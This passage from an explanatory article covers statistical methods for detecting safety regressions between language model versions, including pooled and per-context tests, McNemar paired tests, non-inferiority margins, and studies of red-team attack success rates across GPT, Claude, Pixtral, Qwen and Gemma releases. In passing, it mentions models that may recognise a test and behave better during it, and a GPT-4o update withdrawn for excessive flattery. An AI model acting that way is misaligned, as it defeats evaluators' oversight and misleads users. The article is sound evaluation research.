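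In case A, the bad context adds 18 bad runs to the total, but the difference between the two totals varies by about 9 through chance alone, so pooling catches the change only about half the time. Within the bad context, chance variation is only about 2, so the same 18 runs stand out. In case B, each context gains only two bad runs, which is no more than its chance variation. Together, these gains add up to 40 bad runs, which the pooled test almost always catches.

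The 38% and 6% for case B differ so much because the counts are small. Fisher's test takes the total number of bad runs in a context as given and calculates the probability that so many of them would come after the update. If nothing has changed, each bad run is equally likely to come before or after the update. A context with no bad runs before and eight after therefore has a probability of about (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, which is still above the 0.25% limit. With none before, it takes nine bad runs after the update to raise an alarm, and at a rate of 2% the tester expects four.

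The exact test is also much stricter than the tester intended. If the true rate is 1% throughout, the 20 tests together have a false-alarm rate of about 0.06%, not 5%. A tester who knows the baseline can remove most of this excess strictness by simulating the whole procedure with no change and choosing the threshold that gives 5% overall. Here, that raises the threshold for each context from 0.25% to about 1.85%, and separate tests then detect case A 98% of the time and case B 59% of the time. This threshold is right only for a baseline near 1%. With a much higher baseline, it could produce false alarms in up to 31% of comparisons, so the tester would have to repeat the simulation. The tester can avoid assuming a rate by shuffling the "before" and "after" labels within each context.

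### The sample-size formula

To detect a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each side of the comparison needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

runs. Here $z_\alpha$ is the number of standard errors that the false-alarm limit requires (1.64 for a one-sided 5%, 2.81 for 0.25%), and $z_\beta$ depends on the power (0.84 for 80%). The table gives the runs per side for 80% power.

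| Change in rate | One test at 5% | Each of 20 tests at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 77 | 165 |
| 1% to 3% | 603 | 1,298 |
| 1% to 2% | 1,824 | 3,928 |

A tester with 20 contexts would need about 157,000 runs in total to detect a doubling from 1% in each context separately. If the rate doubled in every context, a pooled test would need fewer than 4,000 runs, or about 91 per context on each side of the comparison. The formula is only a rough guide when it predicts a handful of bad runs, as in the first row, so the tester should check those results with an exact calculation.

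The same formula shows that many published tests are too small to detect small changes in harm rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per model. A test using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect that fall 23% of the time. Kaur assumed these harm rates, so the calculation describes the design of the tests, not the safety of any model.

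Building up a large baseline can reduce the number of new runs needed. With an unlimited number of earlier runs, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 1,212 new runs instead of 1,824. For a rise from 1% to 10%, the saving is only about a tenth, because most of the noise comes from the new runs. A baseline that accumulates over months is useful only if the model did not drift in that time.

### Correcting for many comparisons

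The Bonferroni correction gives each of $m$ tests a limit of $\alpha/m$. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below $\alpha$, whether or not the tests are independent. The number of runs needed per context grows much more slowly than the number of comparisons. Going from one comparison to 20 multiplies the runs by about 2.2, and going to 100 multiplies them by about 2.8. A tester who has already fixed the number of runs will instead miss more changes, as in case B.

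Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and misses fewer changes. The tester sorts the p-values (the probability, if nothing had changed, of a result at least as extreme) from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most $\alpha/m$, the next at most $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. Holm's method is never worse than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni to list which contexts changed. If the tester only wants to know whether anything changed, the two methods give the same answer, because both start by comparing the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$.

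The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the contexts it flags. It finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $i\alpha/m$, and flags that context and all those with smaller p-values. With 20 contexts whose five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.012, and the rest above 0.05, Bonferroni and Holm each flag one context. Benjamini–Hochberg flags all five. In exchange, the tester accepts that a few of the flagged contexts may be false alarms. (The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.)

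The choice should depend on what happens after a flag. If one flag blocks a release, Holm's method is sensible. If a flag only leads to a few hundred fresh runs in that context, the looser method is better, because missing a real change may be much worse than raising a false flag. The tester could even skip the correction in the first round and apply it to the fresh runs.

More elaborate corrections gain power when the comparisons are correlated. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends one, the Romano–Wolf procedure, for comparing several systems on the same 30 or more test items. These corrections gain little when each context has its own prompts and runs, because the results have little correlation. Luettgau and colleagues would replace the separate tests with one hierarchical model, which needs no such correction but pulls the estimate for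 an unusual context towards the average.

### Running both tests

Testers seldom know in advance which kind of change an update will cause, so they can run both the pooled test and the 20 separate tests on the same data. If they split the 5% false-alarm limit equally between the pooled test and the set of separate tests, the pooled test has a limit of 2.5% and each separate test has a limit of 0.125%. By Bonferroni's argument, the overall chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%, even though the tests share data.

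With Fisher's exact test, this combination detects case A about 88% of the time and case B about 95% of the time. The better single test for each case would have detected them 90% and 98% of the time, but the wrong one would have detected them only 53% and 6% of the time. Not having to guess which test to use seems well worth losing two or three percentage points of power.

The split does not have to be equal. A tester who is mainly worried about one dangerous use could give most of the allowance to the separate tests, or a larger share of it to one context, as long as they decide this before seeing the data. Which test raises the alarm is also a first hint about the cause. A general rise might come from a new system prompt or serving stack, while a rise in one context is more likely to involve a particular kind of request.

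Neither test will reliably catch a small change in a single context. Both will usually miss a rise from 1% to 3%, for example, because it adds only four bad runs. Catching such a change reliably requires more runs in that context.

### Behaviours that never appear

For the most serious behaviours, the usual result is zero bad runs. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

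$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, zero bad runs in n runs bounds the rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Zero bad runs in 3,000 therefore bounds the rate at about 0.1%. If those are 100 runs in each of 30 contexts, the 0.1% bound applies only to the average across contexts, and each context on its own is bounded only at about 3%. The behaviour could still occur in almost 3% of runs in one context and never occur in the other 29.

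The 3% bound holds for all 30 contexts at once, without a correction for multiple comparisons. If any context had a bad-run rate above 3%, the chance of seeing no bad runs anywhere would be below 5%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% in every context would take 3,000 runs in each, or 90,000 in total.

A clean result does not show that a behaviour never occurs, though developers sometimes present it that way. Kaur shows that at a true rate of one in 1,000, a test of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of finding nothing. A clean result is also only weak evidence for the modest claim that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%, because it is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower. Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. If the question is whether a rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, zero bad runs in 520 is strong evidence that it has, because that result is about 14 times as likely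 at the lower rate. Even a single bad run would point to improvement, since a rate of 1% would produce about five.

It is hard to tell from a first bad run whether the model has changed. After 3,000 clean runs, the rate of bad runs could still be 0.1%, and at that rate an unchanged model has an 18% chance of producing at least one bad run in the next 200. But if the tester can reproduce the bad run, it shows that the model is capable of the behaviour, which may be reason enough to act.

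For very rare behaviours, a test that probes harder can help more than one with more prompts. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign (an organised attempt to provoke the behaviour) that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed test at the rates above. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and real figures would have to come from trials on reference models, which developers rarely report. A campaign also counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the attacker bases each prompt on the previous answers. The result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test and behave better during it.

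### Why repeated runs count for less than new prompts

All the calculations so far treat runs as independent, which repeated runs of one prompt are not. As in NIST's formulas, repeats do nothing to reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between prompts. With $m$ prompts and $r$ runs of each, the test is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mr}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

runs of different prompts, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. With a ρ of 0.75, 20 prompts run ten times each are worth about 26 separate prompts, not 200. No number of repeats would raise this above $m/\rho$, or about 27.

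Published values of ρ for accuracy tests are high. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found values from 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark, and Arawjo's collection of benchmark results had a median of about 0.75. Repeated ratings by an AI grader can also be highly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one answer by the same grader gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

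For a rare behaviour, ρ could be anything from 0 to 1. If a rate of 2% means that 2% of prompts always produce the behaviour, ρ is 1 and repeats add nothing. If it means that every prompt produces the behaviour in 2% of runs, ρ is 0 and a repeat is as good as a new prompt. A tester who sees no bad runs can't tell which is true. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the rate of about 1.5% if the tester counts 200 independent runs, and about 14% if only the 20 prompts count. The second limit doesn't depend on a guess about ρ.

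A report should therefore make clear whether it counts prompts or runs. Kaur points to the model card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, which lists four flagged prompts out of 328. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. The rate of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.2% (if one response to each flagged prompt was harmful) to 1.2% (if all five were).

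When new prompts are free, a tester should run each prompt once. When each costs as much to write as $c$ runs, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from about

$$r = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

runs of each. With a $c$ of 50, this is about four runs at a ρ of 0.75, and about 31 at 0.05. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example that falls between the two. If the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second run of each question cuts the variance of the score by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

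Repeated runs are more valuable for finding dangerous prompts than for estimating an average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. With one response per request at temperature zero, all but one of the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 1.6% of the requests. The number of requests with at least one harmful answer rose steadily with more samples, and some harmful answers appeared only after thousands of samples. Comparing models by this number changed which ones looked safer.

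A few repeats won't find these cases. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three runs per prompt, because three runs matched the majority verdict from 20 runs 95% of the time. A single run matched it 92.5% of the time. But a majority verdict counts a prompt as safe even if nine of its 20 answers were harmful, so matching it is weak evidence about rare failures. A tester looking for rare failures would do better to run a few prompts very many times. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes choosing these prompts from those that have not failed yet, using their early results and similarity to other prompts.

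### Intervals from small samples

The usual 95% interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for the small samples that many contexts have. With 2 bad runs in 200, it goes from −0.4% to 2.4%, even though a rate can't be negative. With no bad runs, its width is zero, which wrongly implies that the tests have proved the behaviour never happens.

The Wilson interval is nearly as easy to calculate. With $k$ bad runs out of $n$ and $z$ equal to 1.96, it is

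$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

For 2 in 200, this gives 0.3% to 3.6%, and for 0 in 200 it gives 0% to 1.9%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such methods on simulated data with known true rates. With 100 results, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer results it did worse. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one stayed close to 95%. Arawjo's simulations included more extreme rates, from 2% to 98%. With 15 results, the usual interval contained the true rate 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson. At a rate of 2%, about three quarters of samples of 15 contain no bad runs, and in each of those the usual interval contains only zero. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, has the same problem, because resampling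 15 good runs produces only good runs.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which is usually wider than necessary. But in Arawjo's simulations, the exact interval's coverage never fell below 95%, while Wilson's fell to 91% in its worst setting. The exact interval was only about 10% wider on average, and a developer who has promised to keep a rate below some limit should probably accept the extra width.

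Bayesian intervals need some care when the behaviour is rare. The simple version that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary bad run and one imaginary good run, which makes little difference when there are 200 real runs. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same prior to each question separately. The paper proves that this ranks models in the same order as plain averages. But if a tester ran 300 harmful prompts five times each and saw no harmful answers, each prompt would have one imaginary bad run among seven, and the formula would give a harmful rate of 14%, with a standard error of only 0.7 points.

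## Comparing an updated model with its predecessor

A developer who updates a model knows when the change happened and can usually still run the old version. The tester can therefore give both versions the same prompts and look only at those where the results differ, which is more sensitive than comparing two separate samples.

### Counting only the prompts whose result changed

Suppose a tester gives the same 2,000 prompts to both versions, once each. The old version gives 40 harmful answers and the new one gives 60.

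| | New version safe | New version harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 1,925 | 35 |
| Old version harmful | 15 | 25 |

For 1,950 prompts the result is the same, so they give no hint as to which version is worse. The result changed for the other 50. If the two versions were equally safe, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. With $b$ newly harmful prompts and $c$ newly safe ones, the chance of at least $b$ changes for the worse is

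$$p = 2^{-(b+c)}\sum_{r=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{r}.$$

For 35 and 15, this probability is about 0.003. Kübler and colleagues call this the exact one-sided McNemar test, after the statistician who published the original version in 1947. It is one-sided because it tests only for a change for the worse.

A tester who ignored the pairing and compared 40 in 2,000 with 60 in 2,000 would get a p-value of about 0.02. That comparison treats the two sets of prompts as separate samples, one of which might have been harder by chance. But both versions had the same prompts, and they both failed on 25 of them. If their failures were unrelated, they would be expected to share only about one (40 × 60/2,000). Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.49 to 0.35 percentage points.

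The gain depends on how many results change. If a share $f$ of prompts changes in either direction and the behaviour rate rises by $\delta$, the power formula in Kübler and colleagues' paper implies that the tester needs about

$$N = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2 f}{\delta^2}$$

prompts. To detect a rise from 2% to 3% with 80% power, this is about 1,550 prompts if 2.5% of the results change, compared with about 3,010 per version in separate samples. If 4% of the results change, the tester needs about 2,470, because the additional changes cancel out on average and only add noise.

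Using the exact test matters when few results change. The smallest number of changes that can give a p-value below 5% is five, and all five must be for the worse (1/32, or 3.1%). If only three results change, all for the worse, the exact p-value is 12.5%, but the usual normal approximation can give a significant result. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, work out such cases and recommend the exact test for this reason.

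If the tester runs each prompt several times, each prompt has several results instead of one to count. The permutation test that Kübler and colleagues recommend for scores that aren't simply right or wrong also works here. The tester averages each prompt's scores under each version, randomly swaps the labels "old" and "new" within each prompt, and repeats the swapping thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that produce a rise at least as large as the real one. If the test contains families of near-identical prompts, the tester should swap the labels of each family together.

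### How small a change the test can detect

Kübler and colleagues used the test to check whether compressed versions of open models had lost accuracy. They first gave Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) the same 25,282 questions twice, with nothing changed. The score changed on 1.3% of the questions. Using a different software engine, number of processors or type of chip changed 2.4% to 2.8% of the scores. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any of these cases.

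The number of changed scores is therefore a poor measure of damage. Two compressed versions of this model changed almost the same share of scores, 8.7% and 9.0%. One lost no accuracy, while the other lost 0.8 percentage points (p ≈ 0.00002). A rule that flags a model when 5% of its scores change would have flagged both.

The smallest loss reported as significant is 0.29 percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 20,282 questions. The standard error is 0.14 points with pairing and would have been about 0.49 without it, so an unpaired comparison would very likely have missed the loss.

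This result is less certain than it looks. Kübler and colleagues run three tests on each model. One pools all the benchmarks, one uses the largest drop in any single benchmark, and one combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks (Fisher's method). They flag a model if any of the three gives a p-value below 5%, which guarantees only that the false-alarm rate stays below 15%. The pooled p-value for the 0.29-point loss was 0.025, which would have been too high if the 5% had been split among the three tests. The p-value for the 0.8-point loss would still have been well below the threshold.

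They also suggest removing questions whose score rarely changes, since these lengthen the test without adding information. They ran the 8-billion-parameter model ten times with some randomness on a set of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose score never changed. The remaining questions still contained 86% of the changes caused by one kind of compression and 89% of those caused by another. This shortcut is risky for safety testing because it removes every prompt that the old version always handles safely, and a harmful answer to one of those is the regression that matters most.

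### When the old version's scores can be reused

A paired test needs the old version's result for every prompt. Developers often have these results already, because they used them to choose the old version from several candidates. Reusing them saves money but introduces the winner's curse. The candidate with the best score was probably a bit lucky, so its score overstates how good it is.

Chen and Li prove that this luck is harmless when the developer wants to show that an update is better, because the old version's lucky score only makes that harder. If the update is no better, the chance that an exact McNemar test with reused scores wrongly approves it is still at most 5%. With 256 new answers, the developer gets 256 pairs by reusing old scores, but only 128 if both versions have to answer fresh questions.

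The proof assumes that the questions are independent draws from one population. It also assumes that the developer picked the candidate with the highest score, uses the same yes-or-no scoring for the update, and fixed the recipe for the update before seeing any scores. The last condition is easy to break without noticing, for example by trying two recipes and keeping the better one. Chen and Li construct a case with two possible updates, neither of which is better than the old model. The test wrongly approves an update 2.8% of the time if the developer picks one in advance, and 5.3% of the time, slightly above the guaranteed limit, if the developer picks whichever does better on the reused questions.

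Chen and Li also tried the method on updates to two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, including some training recipes they expected to do damage. Reused scores understated the gain from an update by 1.1 to 1.8 points on average, but the additional pairs can outweigh this. In 112 earlier experiments where the update helped, the method with reused scores approved 99 updates, while a test on fresh questions approved 86. In two further experiments planned in advance, the two approaches led to about the same accuracy, but reuse needed fewer new answers.

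Safety testers usually ask the opposite question, whether an update made the model worse, and reusing the old version's test results then produces false alarms. Suppose ten candidates all give harmful answers in 2% of runs on every prompt, and the developer runs 2,000 prompts on each and keeps the one with the fewest harmful answers. The winner will typically show a rate of about 1.5%. An update with the same true rate of 2% will then appear to have made the model half a percentage point worse. Running the old version again corrects this, and is also wise if the grader or the serving stack has changed since the first test.

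### Why "no significant difference" does not show equal safety

A p-value above 5% means only that the test didn't find a rise. Suppose the tester in the first example had used 200 prompts instead of 2,000, and found four newly harmful answers and two newly safe ones. The estimated rise is again one percentage point, but the p-value is 0.34. The data are also compatible with a rise of three points, which would more than double a rate of 2%.

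*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) distinguishes detecting a difference from certifying that there is none, and points out that a small enough test can't detect anything. A developer who releases every update unless a test finds significant harm therefore benefits from running small tests.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing the data, the tester chooses a margin $m$, the largest rise in the behaviour rate that would be acceptable. The update passes only if the data rule out a larger rise. With $N$ prompts and a 5% chance of wrongly passing an update whose rate rises by exactly the margin, the condition is approximately

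$$\frac{b-c}{N} + 1.64\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/N\,}}{N} < m .$$

The left side is the upper limit of the rise. The table applies both tests to four invented results, with a margin of one percentage point.

| Prompts | Newly harmful | Newly safe | McNemar p-value | Upper limit of the rise | Within one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 2 | 0.34 | 3.0 points | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 35 | 15 | 0.003 | 1.6 points | Not shown |
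| 2,000 | 25 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.6 points | Yes |
| 20,000 | 290 | 240 | 0.02 | 0.4 points | Yes |

The first and third results both have a high p-value, but only the third is evidence of safety. In the last row the new version is significantly worse, yet the rise is small enough to accept. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, contains real examples of this. Four models did significantly better in one language than in the other, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, well inside the margin of 10 points. (That test was two-sided, because it had to rule out a large difference in either direction.)

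### Choosing the margin

A margin of 10 percentage points may suit puzzles, but it would allow a harm rate of 2% to rise to 12%. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies its margin better, using 5 points because the better and worse groups of models in the study differ by 30 to 48 points. It also repeats the analysis with margins of 3 and 7 points.

For safety, it makes more sense to base the margin on the harm itself. If a product receives a million relevant requests a month, a rise of 0.1 percentage points means 1,000 more harmful answers. But smaller margins require many more prompts. If the two versions are equally safe and 2.5% of results change, an 80% chance of passing takes about 1,550 prompts for a margin of one percentage point, 6,200 for half a point and 155,000 for 0.1 points. A developer who can't run that many prompts should report the upper limit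 that the test did reach and let readers judge it.

The overall rate can also stay within the margin while one context gets much worse. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) therefore sets a tolerance for each predefined group of inputs, and keeps the old version unless the update passes the test for every group. This doesn't need a correction for multiple comparisons, because an update that is too harmful in one group can't be released without passing that group's test, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing.

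Safe updates often fail when they must pass a separate test in every context. With 20 contexts and 1,550 prompts in each, an update that changes nothing has an 80% chance of passing each test but only about a 1% chance of passing all 20. Raising that overall chance to 80% takes about 3,900 prompts per context, or 77,000 in total. As a compromise, the tester could set strict margins for the few most dangerous contexts and looser ones elsewhere.

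*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) proposes release checks of this kind for companies that build on other companies' models, with separate tests for each area of risk. In exploratory trials across several model versions, these tests found regressions that did not show in the overall figures. Chishti lists setting reliable thresholds among the open problems.

Small increases within the margin can also add up. Ten updates that each raise the rate by just under half a point could together raise it by almost five points, even though each passed against its predecessor. Testers can prevent this by also comparing every update with one fixed reference version. No margin protects against behaviour that the test doesn't measure, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

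A non-inferiority test should use new runs of both versions rather than reuse old scores. Chen and Li's guarantee for reusing old scores covers only claims of improvement. Luck in the old version's scores tends to make the update look worse by comparison here too, but Chen and Li give an example in which reuse makes an update that is truly worse look less bad than it is.

### The prime numbers that GPT-4 seemed to forget

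The best-known comparison of two versions shows how much the choice of questions can matter. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers took this as proof that the model had become worse.

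All 500 numbers in that test were prime. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. A test with only composite numbers would have made the same change look like a large improvement. The critique concluded that GPT-4 had never been able to do the task and that only its default guess had changed.

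Chen and colleagues then revised the test, adding 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes. On the combined set, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version labelled almost 99% of the numbers composite, so it was right on nearly all the composites and almost none of the primes.

The two sets of results are enough to calculate the accuracy each version would have had on other mixtures of primes and composites. If the March version's accuracy on primes was still 97.6%, its accuracy on composites must have been about 70%. The June version's figures are 2.4% on primes and 99.8% on composites. The first two rows of the table are the published results, and the others are calculated from these rates.

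| Share of primes in the test | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95 points |
| 50% | 84.0% | 51.1% | −33 points |
| 11% | 73% | 89% | +16 points |
| 0% | 70% | 100% | +29 points |

About 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so a random sample from the researchers' range would have shown an improvement. The choice of composites also mattered. The critique excluded composites with a factor below 30, and the March version got nearly all the rest wrong. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, more than half of which are even and therefore easy.

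GPT-4 did change between March and June. Its average answer to a prompt asking it to think step by step shrank from 638 characters to 4. The instruction raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June. That would have been a real problem for a company whose product relied on the instruction. But the 95-point fall in accuracy was a poor measure of that problem, because its size depended almost entirely on which answer happened to be correct.

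Safety tests that contain only harmful requests have the same weakness as a test of recognising prime numbers that includes only primes. A new version that refuses everything gets a perfect score. To distinguish better judgement from a change in the default response, the tester also needs harmless requests, preferably similar to the harmful ones.

### Eight multimodal releases

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested two generations of models from four developers. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, half with an image and half with text only. Human raters scored every answer for harm, producing 82,256 ratings. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

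| Older → newer model | All prompts | Text only | With image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

The newer GPT and Claude models did worse overall, and the newer Pixtral and Qwen models did better. The totals also hide changes in opposite directions. GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o on text prompts but was three times as likely to give a harmful answer to a prompt with an image.

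With 726 prompts, a rise from 9% to 19% is far larger than sampling noise, and a change of raters is a more plausible source of error. Seventeen people rated the older models' answers and twelve rated the newer ones', so stricter raters in the second round would have made every newer model look worse. That can't fully explain the results, since two of the four rates fell, but it could have exaggerated the rises and understated the falls. Ford and colleagues also give lower first-round rates for some models in their text than in their table (for Claude, under 3% rather than 9%). The direction of the changes is therefore more trustworthy than their size.

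The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often than their predecessors, which probably explains some of the rise. Users may have welcomed fewer refusals of ordinary requests, but the test can't show whether they did because it contains no harmless prompts.

### Four generations of Gemma

Google's Gemma models have public weights, so testers can still run every generation under the same conditions. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran an automated search on each of four generations for prompts that made it give harmful answers. The search ran three times per model, each from a different random starting point (seed), and another language model judged the answers. The rates in the table are averages over the three searches, except in the last row.

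| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, all categories | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime | 70% | 47% | 83% | 2% |
| Misinformation | 7% | 17% | 80% | 53% |
| Chemical and biological | 13% | 7% | 16% | 0% |
| Copyright | 20% | 34% | 16% | 25% |
| Plain harmful requests, no search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 had the highest overall rate, and each of its three searches gave a higher rate than any search on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But three searches per model are too few to produce a significant result. There are 20 ways to divide six results between two models, three each, and two of them put the three highest results in one group, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. Mitra therefore does not claim significance.

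The row for plain requests is arguably better evidence. All four models received the same 400 requests, and Gemma 3 gave harmful answers about twice as often as Gemma 2. That difference is about three standard errors, even without pairing the two models' answers to each request. A McNemar test, which uses those pairs, would probably show the difference more clearly.

The profiles changed more than the totals did. Gemma 4 was safer overall than Gemma 2, and almost never gave harmful answers about cybercrime, but its rate for misinformation was about three times as high. (This rate varied a lot between searches, with a standard deviation of 31 points.)

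The success rates also depended heavily on how Mitra counted successes. The first version of the paper counted every answer that was not a refusal, which gave rates of 59%, 46%, 69% and 34%. The revised version also requires the answer to be harmful, and its rates are roughly a half to a third as high, in the same order. Some doubt remains about the judge because, although a larger model confirmed 34 of the 46 answers it had labelled harmful, the two agreed on harm overall only slightly more than expected by chance.

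Prompts chosen because they worked on the old version make almost any new version look safer, and pairing does not correct this. When Mitra gave the prompts from one generation's search to another generation, only 1.4% to 7.9% of them produced harmful answers. If a tester had searched for weaknesses in Gemma 2 and reused those prompts on Gemma 3, the rate of harmful answers would have fallen from 19% to between 4.5% and 6.7%, and Gemma 3 would have looked much safer. But a new search on Gemma 3 found a rate of 33.7%. A fair paired test needs prompts chosen without looking at either version's answers. A new search on each version is a useful second test, because real attackers also adapt.

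### An audit that found more stability

The largest of these studies, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026), had more reassuring results. It tested 21 open models on four standard sets of prompts and collected more than 7 million answers. Hasan and Biswas found that over-refusal (the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses) and harmful compliance (the share of harmful prompts that it answers unsafely) were both more stable within a family of models, even over several generations, than between families.

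The differences between families were large. On OR-Bench, one of the prompt sets, DeepSeek-R1-7B answered 29.7% of the harmful prompts unsafely, compared with 0.3% for Llama 3. A tester can therefore infer a lot about a model's likely behaviour from its family. Hasan and Biswas suggest that training after the initial phase shapes this behaviour more than a model's architecture or size does. They conclude that one version is reasonably representative of its family as long as the developer trains for the same goals.

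Their design also has strengths. They gave all the models the same prompts and settings, used the same judges, and took samples large enough to make noise very small. The table shows the two families for which they compared three generations of similar size.

| Model | Over-refusal, ToxiGen | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, ToxiGen | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
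| Llama 2 | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.03% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 | 17.1% | 11.1% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.6% | 3.7% | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.02% | 4.3% |
| Qwen 2 | 2.7% | 2.9% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.2% |

Variation within a model family can be too large to ignore even when it is smaller than variation between families. On ToxiGen, a large collection of statements about minority groups, the Qwen models barely changed, but Llama's over-refusal rose from 6.6% to 17.1% and then fell by half, with margins of error of about 0.2 points. A company that moved from Llama 2 to Llama 3 would have noticed the change. On OR-Bench, harmful compliance in the Qwen family fell from 4.3% to 0.3% in one generation.

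The formal test of the claim is also weak. It compares three generations from each of these two families. Neither result is significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance), which is unsurprising with six models.

The two judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.36). For Llama 3.1 on ToxiGen, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The evidence that refusals of harmless prompts stayed stable is therefore stronger than the evidence that harm rates did.

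### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "stable". Hasan and Biswas compare the changes within a family with the differences between families. Ford and colleagues, like Mitra, ask whether a newer model is worse than the one before it. In Ford and colleagues' results, Claude's rate doubled, which is a regression by the second standard. But both Claude models still had much lower rates than either Pixtral model, so the families were fairly stable by the first.

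The prompts probably explain more. Hasan and Biswas found that Gemma 2's harmful compliance was 0.00% on all four sets of prompts, while Mitra found 5.2% with plain harmful requests and 19.0% after a search. If a test gives a rate of zero for one version, it can't show an improvement in the next, and it will show a decline in safety only if the decline is large enough to appear on easy prompts. The near-zero harm rates in the Llama family could likewise hide sizeable changes in how the models respond to determined attackers.

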